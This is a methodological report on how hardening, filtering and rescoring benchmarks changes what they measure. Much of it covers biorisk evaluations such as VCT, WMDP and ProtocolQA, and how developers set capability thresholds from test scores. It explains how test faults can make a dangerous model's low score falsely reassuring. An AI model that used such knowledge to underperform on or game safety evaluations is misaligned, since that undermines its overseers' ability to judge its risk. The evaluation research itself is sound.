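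The 84% covers only the items that the method flagged, so it doesn't measure how many faulty items the method missed. On GSM8K, none of the three statistics the researchers tried found all the known faults. The method also works best when faults are scattered. If a hardener has put the same trap into most items, results on those items will agree with each other, and a sound item may look anomalous. An item that legitimately requires a second skill can look anomalous too, so reviewers can use the statistics only to choose which items to check.

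Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a fault that affects a whole test. They analysed 1,000 simple deduction items, in which a model is given facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf" and must say what Emily is afraid of. They grouped the items by which models tended to succeed on them. The groups largely matched the correct answers, with items whose answer was "wolf" mostly in one group and those whose answer was "mouse" in another. If the test measured only deduction, the groups should have been unrelated to the particular animals. Differences between models' scores on this test apparently depend partly on which animal each model tends to name.

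A builder can analyse hardened items in the same way. If the items group by type of rewrite, for example with all those that have shortened table labels falling together whatever calculation they require, the models differ in how they handle the rewrite. If the items group by type of reasoning instead, the rewrite probably matters less.

Jiang and colleagues also found that far fewer items in MMLU-Pro than in the original MMLU had low or negative discrimination. The comparison is inexact because it used different models for the two tests, but it suggests that MMLU-Pro's longer lists of options and its new, better-checked questions did not make the test mostly noise.

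### Keeping the items that a model fails

Researchers have known for some years that selecting items by one model's failures can distort comparisons. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied AFLite, an algorithm that trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the items, removes the items most classifiers get right, and repeats until few easy items remain. The researchers used each of 18 models in turn as the filter on four benchmarks, then tested all 18 on what was left.

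Stronger filters lowered nearly every model's score. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest model filtered the items, none scored above 45%, while guessing among the three labels would give 33%. The rankings also changed from filter to filter. Some of this was noise, because most scores now lay between 35% and 45%, where a few items could move a model several places. But the filter also had a systematic effect. A model almost always fell in the ranking, and never rose, when its own base model had filtered the items.

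The filter also favoured disputed items. The five people who originally labelled each MNLI item agreed less often on those that survived a strong filter. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were truly difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They advise builders to test a range of models and not to judge a filtered test's difficulty by the performance of the model used to filter it.

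The models of 2021 were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had to train each one on the task before testing it. Newer results are more reassuring about rankings. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of images and text, kept 7,262 of 23,250 items, dropping those that were too easy or hardly required the image. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.98), and the top three stayed the same. The gap between the five best and five worst models grew from 26.9 to 32.3 points.

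The extent of the filtering probably explains much of the contrast. The best models still scored between 50% and 65% on MMGist, which left room for their scores to differ, while AFLite with a strong filter had brought every model's score close to chance on MNLI and a similar benchmark. On the other two benchmarks, most models stayed far above chance and stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order varied with the filter. The filtered set also contains nearly a third of the original pool, which makes the two rankings agree more than they would on separate items. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, looked for an effect on the model families that had helped filter its questions and concluded that there was none, but it had only three general-purpose models from other families for comparison.

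A stable ranking also doesn't show that a test still measures the same thing. If models that reason well also tend to tolerate clutter, a test could switch from measuring reasoning to measuring tolerance of clutter with hardly any change in the ranking.

### One general factor

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models' results on ten benchmarks using factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between scores. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

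This factor could be something like general intelligence, or it could just reflect differences in model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues for the second view, using 4,395 open-weight models and 19 types of puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In an ordinary factor model, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the puzzle types share, and model size predicted about half of the differences between models on that factor. The thesis then let model size influence the abilities directly and replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. With these changes, no single factor dominated, and the two largest explained 41% and 36%.

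The thesis treats this as evidence that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. Its results point to the curve instead, because a version with the curve but without model size produced almost the same split (41% and 37%). The new model also predicted scores on puzzle types not used to fit it with less error than an existing method (1.16 against 1.47 on average), but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 puzzle types.

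The general factor, whatever it is, makes a high correlation between original and hardened scores easy to get. Almost any two tests will correlate when some of the models are a hundred times larger than others. A test builder learns more by comparing models of similar overall strength. Among those models, scores on a hardened deduction test should correlate more strongly with scores on a separate deduction test than with scores on a test of reading long documents.

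Jiang and colleagues made this kind of comparison on MMLU-Pro. They found four groups of items, had GPT-5 suggest what the items in each group had in common, and then revised its labels. Scores on the group that seemed to need multi-step quantitative reasoning correlated with scores on GPQA and on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, while scores on the items that seemed to need recall or simple explanation did not. This is the pattern one would hope for, but the researchers regard it as descriptive, not as proof that the labels are right.

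### What a comparison with people can show

People sometimes keep their scores on hardened items while models lose theirs, as LogiHard's volunteers nearly did. This result shows that the hardened items require something that people have and the tested models lack or have less of, but it may not be the capability in the test's name. It could be reasoning, care with an unusual answer format, or just more favorable scoring. For example, someone who types a price into a box that accepts only whole dollars can't lose a point for writing "$7.00", but a model answering in free text might.

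A drop in both groups' scores also doesn't show that the added difficulty is relevant to the capability being tested. Lawyers may well make more mistakes after ten pages of recitals, even though getting through the recitals takes patience rather than legal reasoning.

People can show that an item is fair to ask. Specialists who answer without seeing the key, as in the earlier check for wrong keys, can also confirm that the item is solvable. They have to work from the hardened text alone and be scored by the same rule as the models. If they solved the original first, they may answer from memory and miss any change the rewrite made to the problem.

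Difficulty for people is also a poor guide to difficulty for models. Cui and colleagues mention that when people judged which of two Winogrande items was harder, they matched the models' results 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Language models are not good judges of human difficulty either, so a builder who wants to know how hard an item is for people has to test it on people. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was the best of the models at sorting reading and writing questions by how hard they had been for students, but its agreement was only 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate the questions as too easy.

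An experiment comparing people who differ in the capability would be more informative than a single human average. Law students and experienced contract lawyers could each answer original and padded contract items, with different contracts in the two conditions. If the lawyers' lead, measured in logits, stays about the same or grows, the padded items still draw on legal skill. If the padding lowers both groups' scores and the lead shrinks, it has probably added irrelevant difficulty. The result might not apply to models, which may reach their answers differently.

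### Whether the hardened score predicts anything better

People who rely on a test usually care about how a model will perform outside it. The direct check is to collect original scores, hardened scores and success rates on realistic tasks for the same models, then see which scores better predict the success rates. For the contract items, the realistic task might be reviewing a company's actual agreements, with lawyers judging the results.

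Suppose the original scores correlate with success at 0.80 and the hardened scores at 0.85. Suppose also that the two sets of scores correlate with each other at 0.90. With 20 models, the 95% interval for the 0.85 correlation runs from about 0.65 to 0.94, and the difference between the two correlations with success is less than one standard error. A difference this size would need about 90 models to be statistically significant.

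Zhou and colleagues report a much larger improvement with far fewer models. They picked the 1,000 items that their formula rated most informative and compared the resulting ranking of strong models with one based on people's votes between models' answers in two online arenas. On a scale from −1 to 1, the agreement was 0.90, against 0.24 for all the items. The comparison seems to have included only seven models, because nearly all the reported values are multiples of 1/21 and seven models form 21 pairs. If so, 0.90 means that 20 of the 21 pairs were in the same order in both rankings, and 0.24 means that 13 were. The researchers also tested several ways of choosing items against the same votes, so the best result may be partly luck.

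Votes are a questionable criterion for a test of reasoning, because users may prefer an answer for its tone or layout. If the criterion is instead success on realistic tasks with long, messy documents, a cluttered test may predict it better because the test measures how well models handle clutter, which would not make it a better test of deduction. A hardened test can also predict better merely because the models' original scores were all between 97% and 99%, too close together to predict much. In that case, harder but uncluttered items might do just as well, so the comparison should include them.

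Conversely, a test whose items correlate strongly with each other may still predict little. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that structural and predictive tests of validity give conflicting results on economic benchmarks for frontier AI. If a builder finds the same conflict in a hardened test, which result to rely on depends on the claim. A claim about future performance requires scores that predict it, even if the factor structure is clear.

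### Too few models, and too much alike

School tests often have thousands of test-takers, but a language model benchmark rarely has results from a hundred models, and many of those share training data or designs, or derive from the same earlier model. Even the 4,395 models in the thesis on construct validity come from a collection with only 64 distinct architectures.

A standard formula for clustered samples gives an idea of how much information is lost:

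effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number from each developer, and ρ is how strongly models from one developer resemble each other. With 60 models from ten developers and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number of models is about 17. The formula strictly applies only to averages, but estimates of correlations and item parameters become less precise in a similar way. Truong and colleagues found that their method identified more faulty items as they added models and developers. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including large models.

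With too few test-takers, the estimates can be absurdly large. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* reports a shift of 76.6 logits between stronger and weaker students on one item in its student exam, enough to turn an even chance into near certainty. Estimates this large usually mean that the groups' answers separated so completely that the regression had no sensible solution.

Hardened items make the shortage worse because only the strongest models can show whether a very hard item is solvable, and there may be only five such models. In the four-parameter example, the strong model succeeds 88% of the time if b has risen and 71% if d has fallen. A builder would need answers from about 30 models of that strength to tell the two cases apart on one item. Asking one model 30 times would not work, because that model may have a blind spot for the item.

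The builder can instead pool items. If a hundred items have had the same kind of rewrite, a single strong model provides a hundred answers, and the difference between 88% and 71% is about four standard errors. The same calculation for a weak model shows whether it lost more or less. Pooling assumes that the rewrite has about the same effect on every item. The results for translated items suggest that this is often untrue, so a builder should pool only rewrites that change the same feature and check whether a few items account for most of the drop.

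## Altered test formats in dangerous-capability assessments

Before releasing a model, some AI developers test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon. Much of the evidence on biological risk comes from question-and-answer tests, and test builders have made several of these harder as models improved. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the published biology evaluations of eight developers. Automatically marked question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of the evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Four other developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing on the subject.

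Three tests came up most often. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has four-option questions about knowledge related to dangerous work. LAB-Bench covers practical skills in biology research, and one part, ProtocolQA, is about working out why an experiment failed. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Ho and Berg judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated by June 2025. They considered VCT the most informative of the three because its questions draw on practical experience that is hard to find in print.

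Developers don't all use the same test format. The Future of Life Institute, which compares companies' safety practices, lists open-ended ProtocolQA questions among OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 and multiple-choice ProtocolQA questions among Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google also used a virology test with one correct option per question, whereas a VCT question can have several. Readers therefore have to check the format before comparing two companies' scores on what looks like the same test.

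These tests still inform decisions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses VCT and similar tests to rate the biological risk of an open-weight model. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses VCT, WMDP and LAB-Bench, although the models it compares date from 2025. In April 2026, the nonprofit SecureBio, which developed VCT, ran it on versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before their release.

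### ProtocolQA without the answer options

Each ProtocolQA item gives a laboratory protocol (a written procedure) that contains an error, along with a description of the disappointing result. In the original version, the test-taker picks the best remedy from a list. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives an expert baseline of 79.0% for this version. The best model it tested, DeepSeek-R1-0528, scored 76.9%.

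OpenAI removed the answer options and had models write a short answer, which GPT-4o marked. The new baseline was 54%, the score at the 80th percentile of a group of experts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used this version to test gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, after training it further to make it as capable as possible in biology. Although the extra training included protocols with errors inserted by another model, gpt-oss still scored below 54% and only slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1-0528. If the two laboratories used much the same questions, removing the options lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528's score by at least 23 points.

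The experts' scores fell by a similar amount, from 79% to 54%, and the average expert in OpenAI's group presumably scored below 54%. Lucky guesses explain little of the drop. With five options, as in a published example, an expert who knew 74% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 79%. Most of the remaining drop could come from experts recognising listed remedies that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. In that case the open-ended version is a better test of troubleshooting, because a scientist with a failed experiment has no list to choose from. But a failed experiment can have several sensible remedies, and a marker with one expected answer may reject the others, which would make the test harder for reasons unrelated to troubleshooting skill. The two baselines also come from different groups of experts.

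Nobody seems to have separated these causes. A test builder could do so by having the same experts and models answer each question without the options and then with them, and by asking specialists to review the answers the marker rejected.

Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, went further and commissioned 125 new open-ended protocol questions. The protocols are longer and more complex, and for some questions the model must find the error in a published document such as a PDF. The question writers had to choose errors that would clearly spoil the result. The prompt limits the model to naming one important error, so that it doesn't list every possible fault in the hope that one will match. But a model that names a different real fault gets no credit.

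Across the task types that both versions of the benchmark cover, models scored 26 to 46 points lower on the new version. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to open answers and more realistic settings. That is plausible, but the questions also changed, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from the format.

The questions about scientific figures and tables allow a better comparison because each comes in three versions. In the first, the model receives an image of the figure or table. In the second, it receives the whole paper, and in the third, it has to find the paper itself. Scores fell with each step, so part of the difficulty is finding the right source and the right place in it. Researchers do have to do this, but it is a different skill from reading figures. Some of the other tasks had a plainly irrelevant obstacle. GPT-5.2 Pro's interface did not accept the file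 types used in the DNA-sequence tasks, which lowered its scores when the sequences came as files.

Ho and Berg have a more basic objection to ProtocolQA. Its builders inserted artificial errors into public protocols, so a real attacker could look up the correct versions. Wallace and colleagues had to block websites such as protocols.io to stop models with web access from looking them up. OpenAI therefore built a separate test, TroubleshootingBench, from procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists who adapted a published protocol had to change at least several steps significantly. They then described realistic mistakes in carrying out the procedures and the failures that resulted.

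This removes the option of looking up the answer and brings the questions closer to laboratory work. But the comparison with people is imprecise. Twelve experts answered the 52 questions, and OpenAI again used their 80th percentile as the baseline, which is roughly the score of the third-best expert. On a test of this length, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

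The choice of test can also change which model looks most capable. Shanghai AI Lab used BioLP-Bench, an open-ended test in which a model has to find the one mistake that would ruin a protocol and ignore harmless changes. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was nearly at expert level on multiple-choice ProtocolQA but scored 20.9% on BioLP-Bench, where the expert baseline was 38.4%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% on BioLP-Bench, above the experts, although it was 12 points behind DeepSeek-R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. The two tests differ in content as well as format, but a developer that relied on only one could reach the wrong conclusion about either model.

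### All-or-nothing scoring in virology

VCT questions are multi-select, with four to ten statements each. Reflection AI writes the scoring rule as

Accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

where N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set that the model selected. The bracketed term counts 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise.

Under this rule, scores fall quickly as the number of statements grows. The table shows the expected score of someone who judges each statement correctly with a given probability, assuming errors are independent.

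| Statements judged correctly | 4 statements | 7 statements | 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 21% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 48% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 70% | 60% |

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT, on questions from their own areas of expertise. The table suggests that they could have known much more than 22% of the subject, because with seven statements per question, someone who is right about four statements in five would score about the same. The average might also be low because experts disagree with some of the answer keys, which the average alone can't rule out.

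Models now score far above the baselines on VCT and on two tests with the same format, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT).

| Test | Expert baseline | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Best open-weight model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 21–22% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| MBCT | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| HPCT | 31% | 64.7% | 61.0% (Beam) |

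The two VCT scores are not comparable, because SecureBio used 322 questions, many with images, while Reflection AI used the 107 text-only questions of a newer version. Comparisons with experts also need care, because SecureBio often gives each expert only a selection of questions matched to their field, whereas models answer all of them. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took VCT. It also outscored all but one expert on another SecureBio test, which has open answers, and that expert had answered only two questions.

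All-or-nothing scoring makes modest differences in knowledge look large. If every question had seven statements, a VCT score of 22% would correspond to judging about 81% of statements correctly, and 52% to about 91%. This scoring helps a test separate models, but GPT-5.5's higher score doesn't mean it knows more than twice as much practical virology as the experts.

The format removes the shortcut of eliminating distractors, because each statement must be judged separately. It is less clear that the strict scoring makes the test more like real work. Overlooking one cause can ruin an experiment, but a virologist can usually try one remedy and then another. A model that finds four of five causes would be quite useful, yet it gets the same score as one that finds none. The LogiHard experiments also showed that models tend to stop after finding one or two correct options, so some of the lost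 points may come from mishandling the format.

Meta came closest to testing this directly. It worked with outside experts to write 200 questions with one correct answer and 100 with several, all broadly about practical laboratory knowledge. Four models scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on the first set and between 28.7% and 42.2% on the second, which had the stricter format. They ranked in the same order on both. But Meta doesn't say whether the two sets match in content, and the second may have harder questions.

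For a cleaner test, the builder could take the answers that models and experts have already given to VCT and score them statement by statement. If GPT-5.5's lead over the experts shrank much more than the calculation above predicts, the experts would have been losing many of their points to isolated slips. The builder could also give the same models both VCT and Google's single-choice version, using the same questions in each.

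Reflection AI found one obstacle that had nothing to do with the capability being tested. The prompt included an answer template with a dollar sign before the placeholder for the letters, and some models copied the dollar sign. The scoring software then treated their answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before scoring but doesn't report how much it had lowered scores. Reflection AI's main question was whether Beam adds risk beyond comparable open-weight models, so an error that lowered only some models' scores could have affected the safety rating. Meta had a similar problem with badly formatted answers and used a language model to extract them.

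Refusals can lower scores too. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the HPCT questions in SecureBio's tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. Reflection AI counts refusals on its three multi-select tests as wrong answers and doesn't report how many there were. SecureBio avoids much of the problem by also reporting scores on only the questions a model was willing to answer, although those questions may be easier or harder than the rest. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the external content filter switched off, and the model refused no VCT questions.

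### WMDP without the guessable questions

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, has 1,273 questions with four options each. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of them right. They had removed texts about potentially dangerous biology from a model's training data as a safeguard, and they needed a better test to find out whether the model lacked that knowledge.

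O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models only the answer options, to find which questions could be guessed. These models got 50% to 55% right, about twice the rate of blind guessing. The researchers then dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly and kept the other 868. The models' accuracy on those 868, still seeing only the options, works out to 34%, 29% and 27%, close to the 25% expected by chance. A different model might still find cues that these three missed.

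The study compared two small models with 6.9 billion parameters each, one trained on ordinary data and the other on filtered data. Their accuracy in percent was as follows.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 dropped questions | 868 kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Filtered | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

Dropping the guessable questions lowered the first model's score by almost ten points. It also changed how well the safeguard appears to work. The filtered model scores 16 points above chance on the full test, which suggests it kept a fair amount of dangerous knowledge, but only nine points above chance on the remaining questions.

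But the dropped questions also tested some knowledge of biology. The filtered model, whose training data had biology texts removed, did 16.5 points worse on them. The drop should have been small if models had answered only from cues such as length. A likely reason for the drop is that a model needs some biology to see which option is plausible, even without the question. This fits Balepur and colleagues' finding that models given only the options often infer the question.

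The kept questions still seem to be the better measure, because filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over chance on them (from 18 points to 9), compared with a third on the dropped questions (from 48 to 32). So O'Brien and colleagues did remove a shortcut, but in doing so they discarded some questions that also measured knowledge.

Like other filters that keep the questions models fail, this one may also have raised the share of wrong answer keys. If 5% of the original keys were wrong and the filter kept all of those questions, the share would rise to about 7%.

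The team also tried a version in which the model never sees the options together. The model's choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length. The team first removed 197 questions that OpenAI's o3 had identified as making no sense without a list of options, such as those with the answer "Both A and C". On the other 1,076 questions, the filtered models scored at about chance level. This suggests that part of their remaining success on the multiple-choice questions came from comparing options, although the new format may also miss knowledge that a model can use only when it sees the alternatives.

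Unlike the builders of the other two tests, O'Brien and colleagues checked for one kind of irrelevant difficulty. Filtering out biology might also have removed examples of multiple-choice questions, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. So they trained both models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any with flagged biology terms. Both models gained about two points on the kept questions, and the gap between them stayed at just under ten points. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore can't explain the filtered model's lower score. The builder of any hardened test could run this practice comparison.

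Meta still used the full WMDP-Bio test, on which its four models scored between 78% and 86%. Other models get half of these questions right without reading them, so these scores probably overstate what a model knows about biology. They are more useful for comparing models than for judging how much any one model knows.

### Expert redesign and automatic hardening

People designed the changes to ProtocolQA and wrote the questions for VCT. Language models only marked answers or, in Wallace and colleagues' work, produced training material. The WMDP-Bio questions were selected automatically, but for a study of a safeguard, not a decision about releasing a model. Reflection AI, Meta and SecureBio do not describe using a program that rewrites test items until models fail them.

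The nearest example in cybersecurity is a set of 12 challenge templates at Meta, in which the model has to take control of a program by exploiting a weakness in it. Software can produce many versions of each template by randomising how the program arranges its data in memory. The required technique stays the same, but a model can't succeed by repeating exact values from a solution it has seen. The software doesn't search for versions that models find difficult, as HARDEN does, so the method is closer to GSM-Symbolic's changes of names and numbers. Meta doesn't report scores on versions without the random changes, so nobody can tell whether the changes made the challenges harder.

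The four models solved one or two of the 12 challenges, with ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each. According to Meta, they struggled to manage long sequences of steps and guessed where they should have used debugging tools. Both weaknesses matter in an attacker. But Meta gave the models only two basic tools and acknowledges that this may understate their ability. These challenges have always had random layouts and only basic tools, so the low scores can't show how much either contributed.

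A developer could refresh a saturated cybersecurity test with a system like EvoProbe and confirm that each task is solvable by running its reference solution. This check is much harder in biology, where confirming an answer can require specialists or a laboratory experiment.

### What question-and-answer tests leave out

Changing a test's format does little to fix its largest omissions. Ho and Berg point out that written questions don't measure the manual skill people acquire by doing experiments, or their access to laboratories and materials. Written questions also leave out the repeated trial and error of practical work. An open-ended question comes closer to a scientist's reasoning than a multiple-choice one, but the test-taker still only has to write an answer.

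Ho and Berg regard a low score on these tests as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and a high score as ambiguous. But a low score on VCT, for example, is reassuring only if the model fails because it doesn't know virology, rather than because of a copied dollar sign or a refusal.

Reflection AI also tested directly whether its model helps people. It gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for a laboratory project involving a dangerous virus. Ten could use only Beam, and ten could use only Kimi K3, another open-weight model. A specialist marked the plans, which nobody carried out. Nine of the ten people using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi K3 scored zero. Yet both models had scored more than 50% on the text-only VCT questions, where experts scored 21.1%.

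This result is a reason not to treat a high VCT score as proof that a model can guide a beginner. It is weak evidence that the models are safe, because the groups were tiny and one person using Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Some participants with Beam may also have scored zero because the model refused to help them. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. However, people who download an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

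Longer studies in real laboratories would answer more of these questions, but they are too slow and expensive to repeat for every model. Ho and Berg concluded in 2025 that existing evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also thought the evaluations couldn't rule out this possibility, and that Anthropic was therefore largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

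## Setting a capability threshold on a hardened test

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Developers mostly describe these levels in words, such as the ability to help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. Testing that ability directly would mean helping to make a weapon, so a developer chooses a cut-off score on a safer test and investigates further or adds safeguards when a model reaches it. The cut-off is only a proxy for the threshold, and hardening the test can change which capability the cut-off indicates even if the score stays the same.

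### How far current frameworks rely on scores

Of the frameworks published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives scores the most formal role. It sets two levels for each kind of risk. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached one of these levels. But the decision also depends on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests are.

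Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) uses "alert thresholds" meant to warn the company before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. These thresholds can combine test results with expert opinion, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". If a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the dangerous level, the company may adjust the threshold.

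Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) relies least on fixed scores. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has passed a threshold. The policy instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. Its threshold for automated research includes numbers, such as a doubling of the rate of AI progress, but they aren't test scores.

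Most other developers also avoid depending on scores. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names only xAI and Magic as heavily emphasizing numerical benchmarks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve companies it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, partly because they often used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. It calls for developers to commit to measurable indicators with safety margins. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks for "measurable" risk tiers, which may push developers toward numerical cut-offs.

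A flexibly worded threshold lets a developer disregard a faulty score, but it also lets them disregard a score they don't like. Hardening makes it easier to dismiss an unwelcome score, because the developer then has scores on both the original and hardened tests and can argue that either is invalid.

### Ruling out and ruling in

People take a low score on a rule-out test as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and a high score on a rule-in test as evidence that it has one. One test can serve both purposes, but a fault can make it unusable for one and not the other.

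Developers mostly use automated tests to rule capabilities out. If a model stays below OpenAI's indicative thresholds, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk. But a high score often leads to further study by experts or outside testers, so mistakes that lower scores are less likely to be found than mistakes that raise them.

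OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company restricted work with Astra, a model it had not yet released, before establishing that the model had Critical cyber capability. In August 2026, test results and expert assessments led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out that capability. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. After more evaluations, it announced on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. If an awkward answer format had lowered the August scores, OpenAI might have added these protections later or not at all.

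### Two drops with opposite meanings

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that matches human experts on a biology test. The model scores 75% and the experts average 70%, so the developer owes the safeguards. Someone then hardens the test by surrounding each question with irrelevant text. The experts still find what matters 94% of the time, but the model does so only 75% of the time:

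experts: 0.70 × 0.94 = 66%

model: 0.75 × 0.75 = 56%

The model now scores ten points below the experts, although its capability in biology hasn't changed. To match their 66%, it would have to answer 0.66 / 0.75 = 88% of the plain questions correctly. Hardening has unintentionally raised the required score on plain questions from 70% to 88%. A new expert baseline doesn't correct for this, because the clutter affects the experts much less than the model.

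Now suppose that specialists have studied another test and decided that a model would have to know 60% of the answers to be of real help to an attacker. The developer sets the cut-off at 60%. The model knows 50% of the answers, and shortcuts such as picking the longest option get it through 30% of the remaining questions:

0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 65%

The model scores above the cut-off. A builder then rewrites the options so the shortcuts no longer work, and the score falls to 50%. This time the lower score is accurate, so the extra safeguards were unnecessary.

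That conclusion depends on where the 60% came from. If it was the average score of experts who used the same shortcuts, those experts knew only about 43% of the answers (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.30 = 0.60). The cut-off for the rewritten test should then be 43%, and the model would still be above it.

In both examples a model's score drops from above the cut-off to below it, by 19 points in one and 15 in the other. The first drop is falsely reassuring, while the second corrects an error. The developer can't tell which has happened from the scores alone, and so needs the matched versions described earlier before acting on the lower score.

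### Why the errors differ in cost

Missing a dangerous capability could do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. Suppose it does 20 times as much harm, and let p be the probability that a model has the capability. If the harm from unnecessary safeguards is 1 unit, the expected harm is 20p without safeguards and 1 − p with them. The two are equal when p = 1/21, or about 5%, so the developer should add safeguards whenever p is higher.

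The next table applies this to a model that, before any testing, has a 30% chance of having the capability. The first two rows are assumptions, and the last two follow from them by Bayes' rule.

| | Sound test | Test with irrelevant difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model scores below the cut-off | 5% | 40% |
| An incapable model scores below the cut-off | 90% | 98% |
| Chance of the capability after a low score | 2% | 15% |
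| Chance of the capability after a high score | 80% | 93% |

The developer can reasonably go ahead without extra safeguards after a low score on the sound test, but not after a low score on the other test, where the remaining 15% is three times the acceptable level. Irrelevant difficulty makes that test unsafe for ruling the capability out but better for ruling it in, because few incapable models score high despite the added obstacles.

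Shortcuts have the opposite effect. They make a high score weaker evidence that a model has the capability, but they make a low score stronger evidence that it doesn't, since the model failed even with their help. A developer worried only about missing a dangerous capability could leave the shortcuts in and accept more false alarms.

False alarms also cause harm. Safeguards can block legitimate researchers, and they use computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. After several false alarms, a developer may also be tempted to raise the cut-off. So it is worth removing real shortcuts even from a rule-out test, provided the rewrite adds no new obstacles.

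### Medical students who failed flawed items

Medical schools have the same problem when badly written questions make capable students fail. Downing (2005), in *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, examined four science exams with 219 multiple-choice questions. Three raters who had not seen the results found that 100 of the questions broke at least one standard rule, for example by asking which effect will "NOT" occur or by offering "all of the above". Teachers had already set a pass mark for every question, so Downing could calculate which students would have passed on the standard questions alone and which on the flawed ones alone.

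| Exam | Pass mark, standard / flawed | Average score, standard / flawed | Students passing, standard / flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59% / 54% | 75% / 71% | 94% / 89% |
| B | 55% / 55% | 81% / 74% | 94% / 92% |
| C | 58% / 59% | 73% / 58% | 85% / 50% |
| D | 63% / 63% | 69% / 69% | 72% / 73% |

The four exams produced 749 results. In 102 of them (14%), the student passed the standard questions and failed the flawed ones, and in 30 (4%) the reverse happened. Downing concludes that as many as 10 to 15% of students may have been wrongly failed because of flawed questions alone.

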